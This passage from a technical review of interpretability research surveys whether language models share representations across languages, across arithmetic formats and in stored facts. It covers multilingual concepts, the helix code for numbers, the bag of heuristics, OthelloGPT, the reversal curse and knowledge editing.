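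This test can't rule out a brief early phase in which the languages had separate concepts. The first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, just over 1 per cent of the training total, and many answers from the first two checkpoints were gibberish. The separate concepts could have formed and merged before the model could translate well enough to reveal them.

Native speakers also labelled the wrong answers. Near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt", were more common than unrelated words, so the averages carried part of the meaning before they could produce the exact word. As with "avocat", some apparent gains came only from switching between two correct meanings of a word. For the Spanish "mañana", the average changed the answer from "morning" to "tomorrow". Both are correct, but the scoring accepts only one of them.

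Exact matches increased in the last tenth of training, when the developers added sentences translated into several languages. Körner and colleagues suggest that this data improved the alignment between languages. But the share of high-quality text rose from 9 to 34 per cent at the same time, which could also explain the improvement.

A controlled experiment found little benefit from training on translated text. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish, with translated sentence pairs making up 0, 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the data. All four developed similar overlap between the languages in their middle layers. The pairs may have sped up sharing early in training, and they slightly reduced the number of language-specific neurons. These results don't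 directly contradict Körner and colleagues, whose model saw translations between many languages late in training.

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, offer an explanation for why some models share concepts and others don't. They trained transformers of about two million parameters on invented facts, such as where a person was born, written in two artificial languages. The models recalled over 99 per cent of facts in the language they had learned them in, but between 40 and 100 per cent in the other. The models that did badly in the other language went through an early phase in which activations for the same fact differed by language.

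Blum and colleagues trace this separation to two properties of the data: a text's language can help predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention more Spanish cities, and it can be easy to recognise. In separate tests of these properties, adding new facts that evened out the cities across languages improved recall in the other language, even though none of the new facts appeared in both, while writing one language in capitals and the other in lower case made recall worse. On this account, translations help by making the language less predictive of the content. Ordinary web text in English and Finnish may already overlap enough that adding translations makes little difference.

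### What a second language does to English concepts

The proportions of the training languages seem to have little effect on whether a model develops shared concepts. Harrasse and colleagues trained 12-layer models on mixes that were 20 to 90 per cent English and found that the middle layers had the most multilingual latents in every mix. But the content of the concepts could still depend on the mix. For example, a model trained on both English and Chinese might associate "wedding dress" with red more strongly than a model trained only on English would.

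Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this in *Double Trouble* with 40 models of 310 million parameters that shared an architecture, tokeniser and training method. Some learned one language, while others learned English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, French and Persian. A bilingual model cannot match an English-only model in both the amount of English and total training, so the researchers compared models matched on each separately. They ran each comparison twice, once with the same English documents for both models and once with different ones, giving 32 comparisons across the eight languages.

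Separately trained models use different coordinates, so their activations can't be compared directly. Mukherjee and colleagues took the vectors for 3,000 common English words from each model, as the rows of matrices A and B, and found the rotation W that minimised

‖AW − B‖².

A rotation removes the difference in coordinates while preserving all distances and angles between a model's concepts. The researchers then compared 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as white and red. In each model, they drew a direction from one end of each contrast to the other and measured each concept's position along it. The disagreement between two models is the average absolute difference between these positions.

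Two English-only models that differ only in their random seed also disagree, so the researchers subtracted this level of disagreement. The table shows the disagreement that remained for activations inside the network.

| What the models have in common | English documents | Disagreement between English-only runs | Median extra disagreement with a second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 2.26 | 0.16 |
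| Amount of English | Different | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 3.20 | 0.32 |

The extra disagreement was positive in all 32 comparisons. It was close to zero in the token embeddings, the vectors the model starts from, and was largest on average in the middle layers.

The effect is consistent but small, adding about 7 to 17 per cent to the disagreement produced by chance. The models were trained on at most 100 million tokens, which may be why even English-only runs differed so much. On another measure, based on each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, disagreement was 0.772 between English-only runs and 0.787 with a second language.

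The controls also don't fully isolate the effect of the second language. The bilingual model trains for twice as long as the English-only model when both see the same amount of English, and it sees half as much English when total training is equal. These differences could affect the results, because English-only runs disagree more after longer training. Comparing English-only models trained for different lengths of time would show how large the effects are.

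The second language shifted words for ordinary physical things, such as body parts, at least as much as culturally loaded concepts. Mukherjee and colleagues also give examples of concepts that moved in opposite directions depending on the second language. But some of these examples could be due to chance, because they trained only one bilingual model per condition. The random seed moves a typical concept much further than the second language does.

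Chinese training text could affect English concepts because the two languages share them, but it could also do so because separate concepts compete for the same neurons. Mukherjee and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Checking whether an English concept moves towards the same concept's position in a model trained only on Chinese might distinguish the two explanations.

### Language identity at every layer

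Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, dispute the many accounts of multilingual models that describe the first and last layers as specific to each language and the middle layers as neutral. They studied the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, using 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They averaged the activations over each sentence, then over all the sentences in a language to find its centre.

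At every layer, at least 96 per cent of the sentences in each language were closest to their own language's centre. A simple classifier trained to recognise about 200 languages had an average F1 score across the languages of 0.91 at the first layer and at least 0.88 at every other layer.

These results rule out middle layers with no trace of the language, but they are compatible with a fully shared code for content. Suppose that each sentence's activation is a content vector c, identical in every language, plus a fixed offset for the language. Because the sentences are translations, content has the same average c̄ in each language. If d is the difference between the Portuguese and Spanish offsets, a Portuguese sentence's squared distances to the two centres are

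‖c − c̄‖² to the Portuguese centre, and
‖c − c̄ + d‖² to the Spanish centre.

Averaged over all sentences, the squared distance to the other language's centre exceeds the squared distance to the sentence's own centre by exactly ‖d‖², where d is the difference between the two languages' offsets. Any difference in offsets therefore puts sentences closer to their own centre on average, and a large enough difference does so for nearly every sentence. Martins and Dunn use cosine distance on rescaled activations, but the same reasoning applies. They conclude that language is the main factor organising the activations, but this test can't establish that, because averaging removes the content from the centres. They accept that the middle layers may also contain concepts shared between languages.

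Martins and Dunn also tested 70 strings that could be either Portuguese or Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". From the fourth layer on, the strings were usually closer to the Spanish centre, which Martins and Dunn interpret as a preference for Spanish. At layer 15, however, every string was closest to the French centre, including those with clearly Portuguese or Spanish context. The strings came from news sources, so their positions may partly reflect differences between news text and parliamentary speech.

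### One code with offsets, or separate codes close together

Languages can share a concept in a model even if the concept's position depends on the mix of languages in the training data. The criterion of correct change concerns whether the languages in one model use the same representation, regardless of where that representation lies in another model. A shared concept may therefore be a compromise between the associations in each language rather than neutral, and for "wedding dress" that compromise could be slightly wrong in both.

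To make this more precise, we can write the activation for a concept in a given language as

h = m + c + l + i.

Here m is the average over all concepts and languages, c is what the concept adds in every language, and l is what the language adds to every concept. The remainder, i, is specific to that concept in that language. If the languages share one code with offsets, i is close to zero. The change from "small" to "large" is then nearly the same in English and French, because m and l cancel when we subtract one activation from the other. If the languages have separate codes, i is not negligible, and the two changes differ.

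When separate codes lie close together, i is small but the model still uses it, and many common measurements can't detect this.

| Measurement | One code with offsets | Separate codes close together |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the language from activations | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Find a sentence's translation by similarity | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Fit a rotation from one language to another | Succeeds | Succeeds |
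| Compare the change between two concepts across languages | Same, apart from noise | Consistently different |
| Apply a change found in English to French | Works as well as one found in French | Works less well |

The rotation test fails because fitting a rotation can hide the difference it is meant to detect. Zhou and colleagues used models trained separately on different languages, which certainly had separate codes. The nearest activation in the other model belonged to the right translation 0.2 per cent of the time without a rotation and 88.7 per cent of the time with one. A fairer test within a single model would remove the offsets but allow no rotation.

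Subtracting a language's average activation removes both that language's offset, l, and the average over all languages, m. This matters because m alone makes all activations look alike. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) subtracted each language's average in one vision-language model, and the gap in cosine similarity between matching and unrelated items rose from 0.18 to 0.66. Much of that improvement may come from removing m. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) isolates l by subtracting the average over all languages from each language's own average.

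Models use something like the offset l to set their output language. Leino and Tiedemann computed a vector from translated sentences and added it at every layer while their models continued English stories. The models switched to Finnish and wrote it almost as fluently as when they continued Finnish stories. This is evidence for an offset, but it doesn't show whether i is zero, because the models could produce fluent Finnish either way.

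The patching results are more informative about i. Averaging a concept over languages dilutes i but didn't usually make the answers worse, which suggests that i contributes little to naming a concept. However, Körner and colleagues tested only nouns with listed translations, for which a shared code is most likely to be enough.

Even if i is zero, different neurons in each language could produce the same activations. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) tested this with billion-parameter models trained on English and one of German, French, Arabic or Chinese. For facts that a model knew in both languages, they found the 100 neurons that mattered most in each. They removed the first language's neurons, measured the damage to the answer in the second, and divided this by the damage from removing the second language's own neurons. Before dividing, they subtracted the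 damage from removing neurons for a different fact.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the languages depend equally on the same neurons. The ratios ranged from about 0.10 for Arabic to 0.61 for German, depending partly on the tokeniser, so the sharing was only partial. But a ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a model stores the fact twice, because some of the neurons may respond only to the words of the question.

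Tokenisers that gave the second language more of the vocabulary made the activations for translations more similar in the early and middle layers, and raised the ratio for German, French and Arabic. But they barely changed how much bilingual training helped or hurt the model's predictions compared with training on one language. Similar activations therefore don't guarantee that learning in one language improves predictions in another, although a second language also takes up model capacity, which could hide a benefit.

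In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained models on several artificial languages for moves in the board game Othello. They found that a representation common to the languages was not enough for learning to transfer between them. Transfer improved when the languages also shared the same outputs, which suggests that separate output mechanisms had been part of the problem.

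## Tracing arithmetic and game rules inside trained models

Two languages can share a representation inside a model even if separate mechanisms produce it. Tasks whose correct steps are easy to write down, such as arithmetic or board games, help show whether the mechanisms are shared too. The evidence from these tasks concerns both directions in the activations and single neurons. A neuron has a fixed set of weights, so if it does the same job in two contexts, the contexts share part of a mechanism as well as a result.

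### How a model encodes a number

Llama 3 8B represents every whole number up to 999 as a single token, so the token for 423 doesn't show its individual digits. The model seems to learn them anyway. When it adds several numbers and gets the total wrong, its answer tends to have most of the right digits but can be far off in value, such as 523 instead of 423. A model that placed numbers only along a line would mostly make small errors. One explanation is that models encode each decimal digit separately, on a circle with ten positions.

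Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a code for the whole number. They studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, as they added numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a number a has one coordinate that grows with a, and a position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100:

(a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)).

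This code is called a generalized helix because going round a circle while climbing steadily traces a helix. The circle with period 2 records whether the number is odd or even, and the circle with period 10 records its last digit.

To test whether GPT-J uses this code, they ran it on a sum and replaced its activation for the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number. They measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer to the sum with the new number. The table compares this increase with those from inserting the new number's real activation and from inserting an approximation of it built from nine principal components, to match the helix's nine coordinates.

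| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix captures most of what the model uses to add and subtract. On the other three tasks, it does worse than the principal components, so the model probably also uses something the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a new helix for each task, so the tasks share a shape but not necessarily the same directions. GPT-J's encoding of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, and they infer that it represents three-digit numbers differently.

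Similar codes appear in many other models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that linear probes on eight models of 124 million to 671 billion parameters could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. Remainders after division by 7 or 9 were readable only in larger or newer models. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found the codes of different model families similar enough to be broadly interchangeable. But two models can share a code without either using it in every context.

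### Adding by rotation

On the circle with period 10, adding 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so 8 is at 288 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding these angles gives 468 degrees, which is a full turn plus 108, the position of 3. This is the last digit of the sum, 13, but 3, 13 and 23 all have the same position on this circle.

On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 8 is at 28.8 degrees, 5 is at 18, and their sum is at 46.8, the position of 13. This circle identifies the number, but 12 and 14 are so close that a small error could lead to the wrong answer. The circle with period 2 helps here because it puts 13 on the opposite side from both. (Small networks trained only on modular addition combine several circles for the same reason.)

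A network stores coordinates and not angles, so it needs some equivalent of the rule

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

For 8 and 5, this gives 0.309 × (−1) − (−0.951) × 0 = −0.309, which is the cosine of 108 degrees.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the process through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. However, the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. Rotation describes the inputs and outputs of the MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18, but the blocks may compute the outputs in some other way.

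### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models and concluded that they do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by using a single algorithm.

The researchers gave Llama 3 8B problems such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find the components that affected its answers. The resulting circuit recovered 96 per cent of the model's performance. They then patched single neurons in the MLP blocks from layer 16 onward. For each of the four operations, they kept the 200 most important neurons in each layer, which gave 3,200 neurons per operation.

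To classify a neuron, the researchers compared the problems that activated it most with the problems that fit a simple rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". If the overlap was above 60 per cent, they counted the neuron as following that rule. They classified 91 per cent of the neurons this way, though they chose the rules themselves after looking at activation patterns.

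Many of these neurons also make certain answers more likely. For 226 − 68, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises the scores of numbers in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Other neurons raise the scores of other sets of numbers that include 158, and these small increases add up to give 158 the highest score.

When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. Silencing neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 neurons per layer for rules that applied to the problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The rules developed gradually over training, without the sudden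 change seen in grokking.

The bag of heuristics and the helix may partly be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 implements one of the simple rules. Its response also repeats every 10, so it could help place the sum on a circle.

### Many parts and many contexts

An efficient method can have many parts, so a bag of heuristics is not necessarily a fragmented representation of addition. Children learn to add with a table of digit pairs and a rule for carrying. They don't use the entry for 6 + 9 when they add 3 and 4, but they use the same entry for shopping bills and for dates. Their method would be fragmented if they had one table for bills and another for dates.

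The number of heuristics therefore matters less than whether the model uses each one in every context where it applies. Nikankin and colleagues couldn't test this, because they wrote all their problems in one format.

They did find that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Adding and multiplying are different tasks, so this isn't fragmentation either. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) shows that related operations can share parts. Researchers put a trained addition network inside a larger untrained one and trained the whole network on addition and subtraction. It reused the addition circuits extensively for both.

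Rules tied to a range of values are harder to classify. Correcting the neuron for results between 150 and 180 would not help with results between 350 and 380, although addition works the same way in both ranges. If we count the size of the numbers as a context, these rules are fragmented.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The Anthropic researchers who traced the opposite of "small" in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how it adds 36 and 59. They found two paths that run in parallel:

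1. The first path estimates the size of the sum. Latents for approximate values feed into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a latent for sums near 92.
2. The second path finds the last digit. Latents for the final 6 and the final 9 feed into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This works like an entry in a lookup table, and it activates a latent for sums ending in 5.
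3. The two results combine near the output. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The estimate can be off by as much as four and still lead to the right answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, so its explanation could not be used to identify the mechanism.

They then looked for other texts that activate the lookup latent for 6 and 9. One was a table of astronomical measurements, in which earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and a new one began at minute 6. Claude predicted that the new period would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which contains no written sum. The journal's first volume dates from 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995.

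When the researchers replaced this latent in the citation with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. They had found the latent in a plain sum, so at least one of the many parts of Claude's method seems to be unified across very different contexts.

Other steps are specific to each context. In the citation, separate latents supply information about when the journal was founded, and the researchers don't know how Claude recognises that it needs to add. The steps after the lookup can also differ. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the latents for 4 + 5 would normally lead Claude to answer 9, but other latents detect that the calculation is unfinished, and Claude multiplies the 9 by 3.

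### One adder for sums, months and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. Language models represent the months on a circle, so a model could instead find the answer by going halfway round.

To show this, they swapped parts of the activations at layer 18 between different kinds of question. After a swap from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". These swaps worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself. In the other direction, swaps from months into sums gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, over 60 per cent of the time, and never produced a month. For example, a swap from "six months after August" made the model answer 14 or 114.

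The swaps also helped locate errors. The model often answers wrongly when the offset is long, as in "twenty months after October". When it had got a months question wrong, swapping from that question into a sum still produced the correct total, such as 30, in 63 per cent of cases. In these cases the model added correctly but converted the total to the wrong month. A behavioural test would have suggested that it had a worse adder for months.

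Separate adders could still pass such a swap test if they represented their results in the same way, but the evidence from neurons makes this much less likely. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP neurons, that write to the directions for the sum. Silencing them cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while silencing all the other MLP neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86 per cent.

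All the neurons the researchers found for months and weekdays belong to this set, and so do all but one of the neurons for hours. They respond in similar patterns in each task. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than the natural cycles of 7 days, 12 months and 24 hours. When the researchers silenced only the two neurons with period 2, the model gave less probability to the right month and more to the months next to it.

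This is the best evidence here that a single mechanism with many parts serves several contexts. It comes from one model and from questions that count forwards, although *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) also reports a subcircuit shared across tasks that count down.

### Symbols, word problems and code

The same calculation can also be written in different formats. Llama 3 8B got 75 per cent of multiplications right in symbols, 97 per cent in Python code and 65 per cent in word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether such gaps mean that the model uses different neurons for each format. They identified the most important neurons for each format separately. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell when they included less important ones.

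They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications. They conclude that the failures mostly come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

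That conclusion is a little too strong. The copied activations came from layer 16 onward, where the model is already forming its answer, so they may have carried the right answer into the failed run. The error could have begun earlier, in steps that differ between formats. Naganna and colleagues cite evidence of such a difference from Mamidanna and colleagues, who found that the attention heads that move numbers to the last token in plain sums are not enough for word problems or code.

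On average, only 31 per cent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, although the rules they matched overlapped considerably.

### Numerals, notations and units

Evidence on different ways of writing a number is more mixed. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares digits with words, such as "17" and "seventeen". The researchers selected neurons that responded most strongly around a particular number written in digits, then measured the same neurons' responses to number words. The average correlation between responses to the two forms was 0.59 to 0.70 in Llama, Phi and Mistral models, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. In Qwen models it ranged from 0.01 to 0.64, so some of them may encode the two forms quite separately.

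In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) compared ordinary decimals with scientific notation. In Mistral 7B, one linear probe trained on both predicted a number's size almost perfectly. But a probe trained only on decimals explained 56 per cent of the variance in size for numbers in scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34 per cent for decimals. The two notations therefore share a usable direction, but each also has regularities that don't carry over to the other.

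Seven small models were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time when asked which of two numbers was larger if one was in each notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Probes could read the correct comparison from the models' activations more than 90 per cent of the time. As with the miscounted lists, the information was present, but the models often failed to use it in their answers.

Units add another step. To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a model could convert both to metres. It could also compare the numerals and the units separately and add the differences on a logarithmic scale:

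log₁₀(110 / 1.2) + log₁₀(1 cm / 1 m) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04.

The result is negative, so 1.2 m is longer. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* that models do something like a rough version of the second method. In close comparisons of metric lengths, two cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76 per cent of the variation in one Qwen model's preferences. Rough values for the two lengths on a common scale explained only 3 per cent. Changing the activations for the numeral and unit differences also controlled the answers better than changing those for the two lengths.

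The model therefore seems to make little use of a single variable for length that would treat 120 cm and 1.2 m alike. But this is not clearly fragmentation, because the model uses the same two cues for every pair of lengths, and Sasaki and colleagues found the same pattern for mass. The model's method is inaccurate mainly because the cues are coarse. Researchers could test whether length and mass share a mechanism by changing the unit cue for length and checking whether comparisons of mass also change.

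### One board and many local rules

OthelloGPT is the clearest example of a model with a unified representation of a result but no unified way of computing it. It is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves, without being given the board. Each move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole position.

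Researchers at first needed non-linear probes to read the board from the model's activations. Linear probes worked once researchers trained them to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". The model represents a black disc on Black's turn the same way as a white disc on White's turn, so one representation serves both players.

Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, edited the model's internal board by changing the activations along the probes' directions. The model then almost always predicted only moves that were legal on the edited board, so its representation of the board is unified by the criterion of correct change.

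However, the model seems to compute the board state piecemeal. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* presents evidence of many independent rules that each deal with a small part of the board, though this evidence doesn't rule out a general algorithm that runs alongside them. If the model relies mostly on the local rules, correcting how it flips discs in one corner would not correct it in the opposite corner, even though the same game rule applies to both. The computation would then be fragmented in its mechanisms and weights.

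This bag differs from the one in Llama's adder, where the 28 addition neurons perform different parts of one computation and work together in every task tested. OthelloGPT's local rules perform much the same computation in different places.

The model's architecture may explain the repetition. OthelloGPT reads one move at each input position, so it applies the same weights to every move, but it doesn't have to use the same weights for different squares. One commenter on the post considers it plausible that local rules are close to the best this architecture can do, since even a general rule would have to be repeated for each place it applies.

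Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, is also a transformer, but it treats each square as a token and so applies the same weights to every square. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network represents good future moves and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on these representations. This suggests that it doesn't rely only on simple heuristics. The two networks play different games and were trained on different tasks, so we can't credit this result to the shared weights alone. A more direct test would be to train an Othello model with one token per square and check whether a correction in one corner carried over to the others.

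## Whether one stored fact answers every question about it

A model computes a sum each time it is given one, but it has to store a fact such as "Paris is in France" in its weights. It may need that fact to say where Paris is, to list French cities, or to name the currency used in Paris. The fact is unified if the model uses one stored item to answer all these questions. Researchers test this mostly at the level of weights and mechanisms, by teaching or changing a fact in one form and asking the model about it in another.

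### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and traced how the models reached the answer ("Apple"). They found three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLP blocks add information to the last token of the subject. For "Iron Man", the vector comes to favour words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".
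2. The relation, here "is owned by", passes to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads use the relation to pick the right attribute out of the subject's vector.

Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, which fits the order of the steps.

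On this account, every question that begins from Beats Music uses the same enriched vector. The facts inside that vector can still be separate entries. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer in which each subject's vector is a stack of answers, with one block of numbers for each relation, and the relation selects a block. The vector's length grows in proportion to the number of relations but only with the logarithm of the number of subjects, so this is a cheap way to store many facts. (The construction proves that a transformer can recall facts this way, which is weaker than showing that trained ones do.)

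The account also implies that a stored fact works in one direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which a single large weight connects a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature, so that the first activates the second. That weight would not activate the bridge feature when a text mentions San Francisco.

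Later work has complicated the first step. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) added noise to the subject so that a model could no longer recall the fact, then restored one component at a time to see which restored the answer. Early MLP blocks mattered most in GPT and Llama models, but early attention mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. However, severing those attention layers in a second test barely changed the result. Choe and colleagues attribute this to the second test not fully suppressing attention. A third test, which set the outputs of several layers to zero, supported the first. Where a fact appears to be stored therefore depends on the model and the test used.

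### Facts that work in one direction

A model that learns a fact from left to right may be unable to use it from right to left. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Reversal Curse* with invented celebrities. They trained GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. Another 30 facts put the description first. They also included other facts in both orders to help the model learn that such sentences are reversible.

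| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a model had learned the name first and was then prompted with the description, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models and a model trained on many more examples did no better.

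The failure is milder with real facts. When Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-4 a celebrity's name, it could name the parent 79 per cent of the time, but when they gave it the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name her son. This evidence is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its training may have taught it to avoid questions about private people. However, Llama models without that kind of training had the same difficulty.

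Models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. If a prompt states that A is B, GPT-4 has no trouble answering a question about B. So the model can apply the general rule that such statements work both ways, and the reversal curse is a failure to retrieve the fact from the weights rather than a failure of logic. This doesn't settle how the weights store the fact, because a fact stored only once can still be hard to look up from one direction. For example, a printed phone book contains each number once, but a reader who understands it perfectly still can't easily find a name from a number.

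The reversal curse alone is also weak evidence of fragmentation, because the model apparently has nothing stored for the reverse order. Only a model that can answer in both orders could be using two separate entries.

### What it takes to escape the curse

Changing the training objective often helps models answer reversed questions. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM answered about 80 per cent of reversed questions on a task where Llama answered none, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models also did much better on reversed questions.

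But these methods may simply teach the model the second direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* by training models to fill in hidden words in sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", which sometimes meant predicting the name from the description. With invented celebrities, a BERT model trained this way answered 86 per cent of reversed questions, and a Gemma 3 model trained on a similar task answered 45 per cent. Both scores fell to zero when the name was never hidden, so neither model learned to get from the description to the name without practice at predicting the name.

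They then compared the activations for a fact and its reverse, and found them about as far apart as those for different facts. They also used a linear probe to look for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse, and found none. They conclude that the models probably store two entries. The ablation is stronger evidence for this than the activation results. The researchers recorded the activations just as the model was about to answer. Since the two questions have different answers, those activations would differ even if both answers came from one entry. The researchers also looked only for linear relations, and did not intervene inside the models to test whether altering one direction of a fact altered the other.

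Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest why two entries form. They trained transformers on facts in which each person was a single symbol with its own vector. These models learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means always ranking the right answer first. When each person had a name made of two tokens, as in ordinary text, accuracy was 0.0 per cent.

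Wang and Sun suggest two causes, which correspond closely to fragmentation and entanglement. The first is that a model represents a person one way in its lower layers, when it reads the name as a subject, and another way in its upper layers, when it predicts the name as an answer. What it learns using one representation is then not attached to the other. To test this, they had the model predict a representation of the person instead of the name's tokens, and used the same representation for reading and answering. Reversal then worked quite well.

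The second cause concerns people with similar names. Suppose that an MLP layer builds the vectors for two people, a and b, from hidden activations α and β. If gₐ and g_b are the gradients of the error for each, one training step of size η changes a by

−η‖α‖² gₐ − η(α · β) g_b.

The first term is the change needed for a. The second is a change meant for b, and its size depends on how much the two sets of activations overlap. Learning about John Smith therefore disturbs what the model has stored about John Brown. When up to 20 people shared each first or last name, the performance of some deeper models fell almost to zero. A memory layer that keeps the activations apart restored much of the lost performance, but only in models that already used one representation for both roles.

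These experiments make it plausible that a split between subject and answer causes the curse. They used invented names and gave the model the location of each person's representation, so they don't show that a language model could learn to unify the two by itself.

### Editing a fact

A more direct test is to change a fact that a model already has. Knowledge editing methods do this by altering a few weights, typically in the MLP blocks, until the model completes a given prompt differently. By the criterion of correct change, if the fact is unified, the model should then give the new answer wherever the fact is relevant.

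Editing a fact does not also change its reverse. Berglund and colleagues note that one well-known editing method works in only one direction, and Wang and Sun cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues in which editing a fact did not update its reverse.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) extended the test to other consequences of an edit. If a footballer changes clubs, the model may also need to update the player's league, and it should name the new club when asked about the player by nickname, but the player's place of birth should stay the same. The leading editing methods often failed to make the related changes. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), performance was worst on questions that need two steps and fell further as the number of steps increased.

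The way these methods work explains some of the failures. In its simplest form, an edit adds one term to a weight matrix W, giving

W + ukᵀ.

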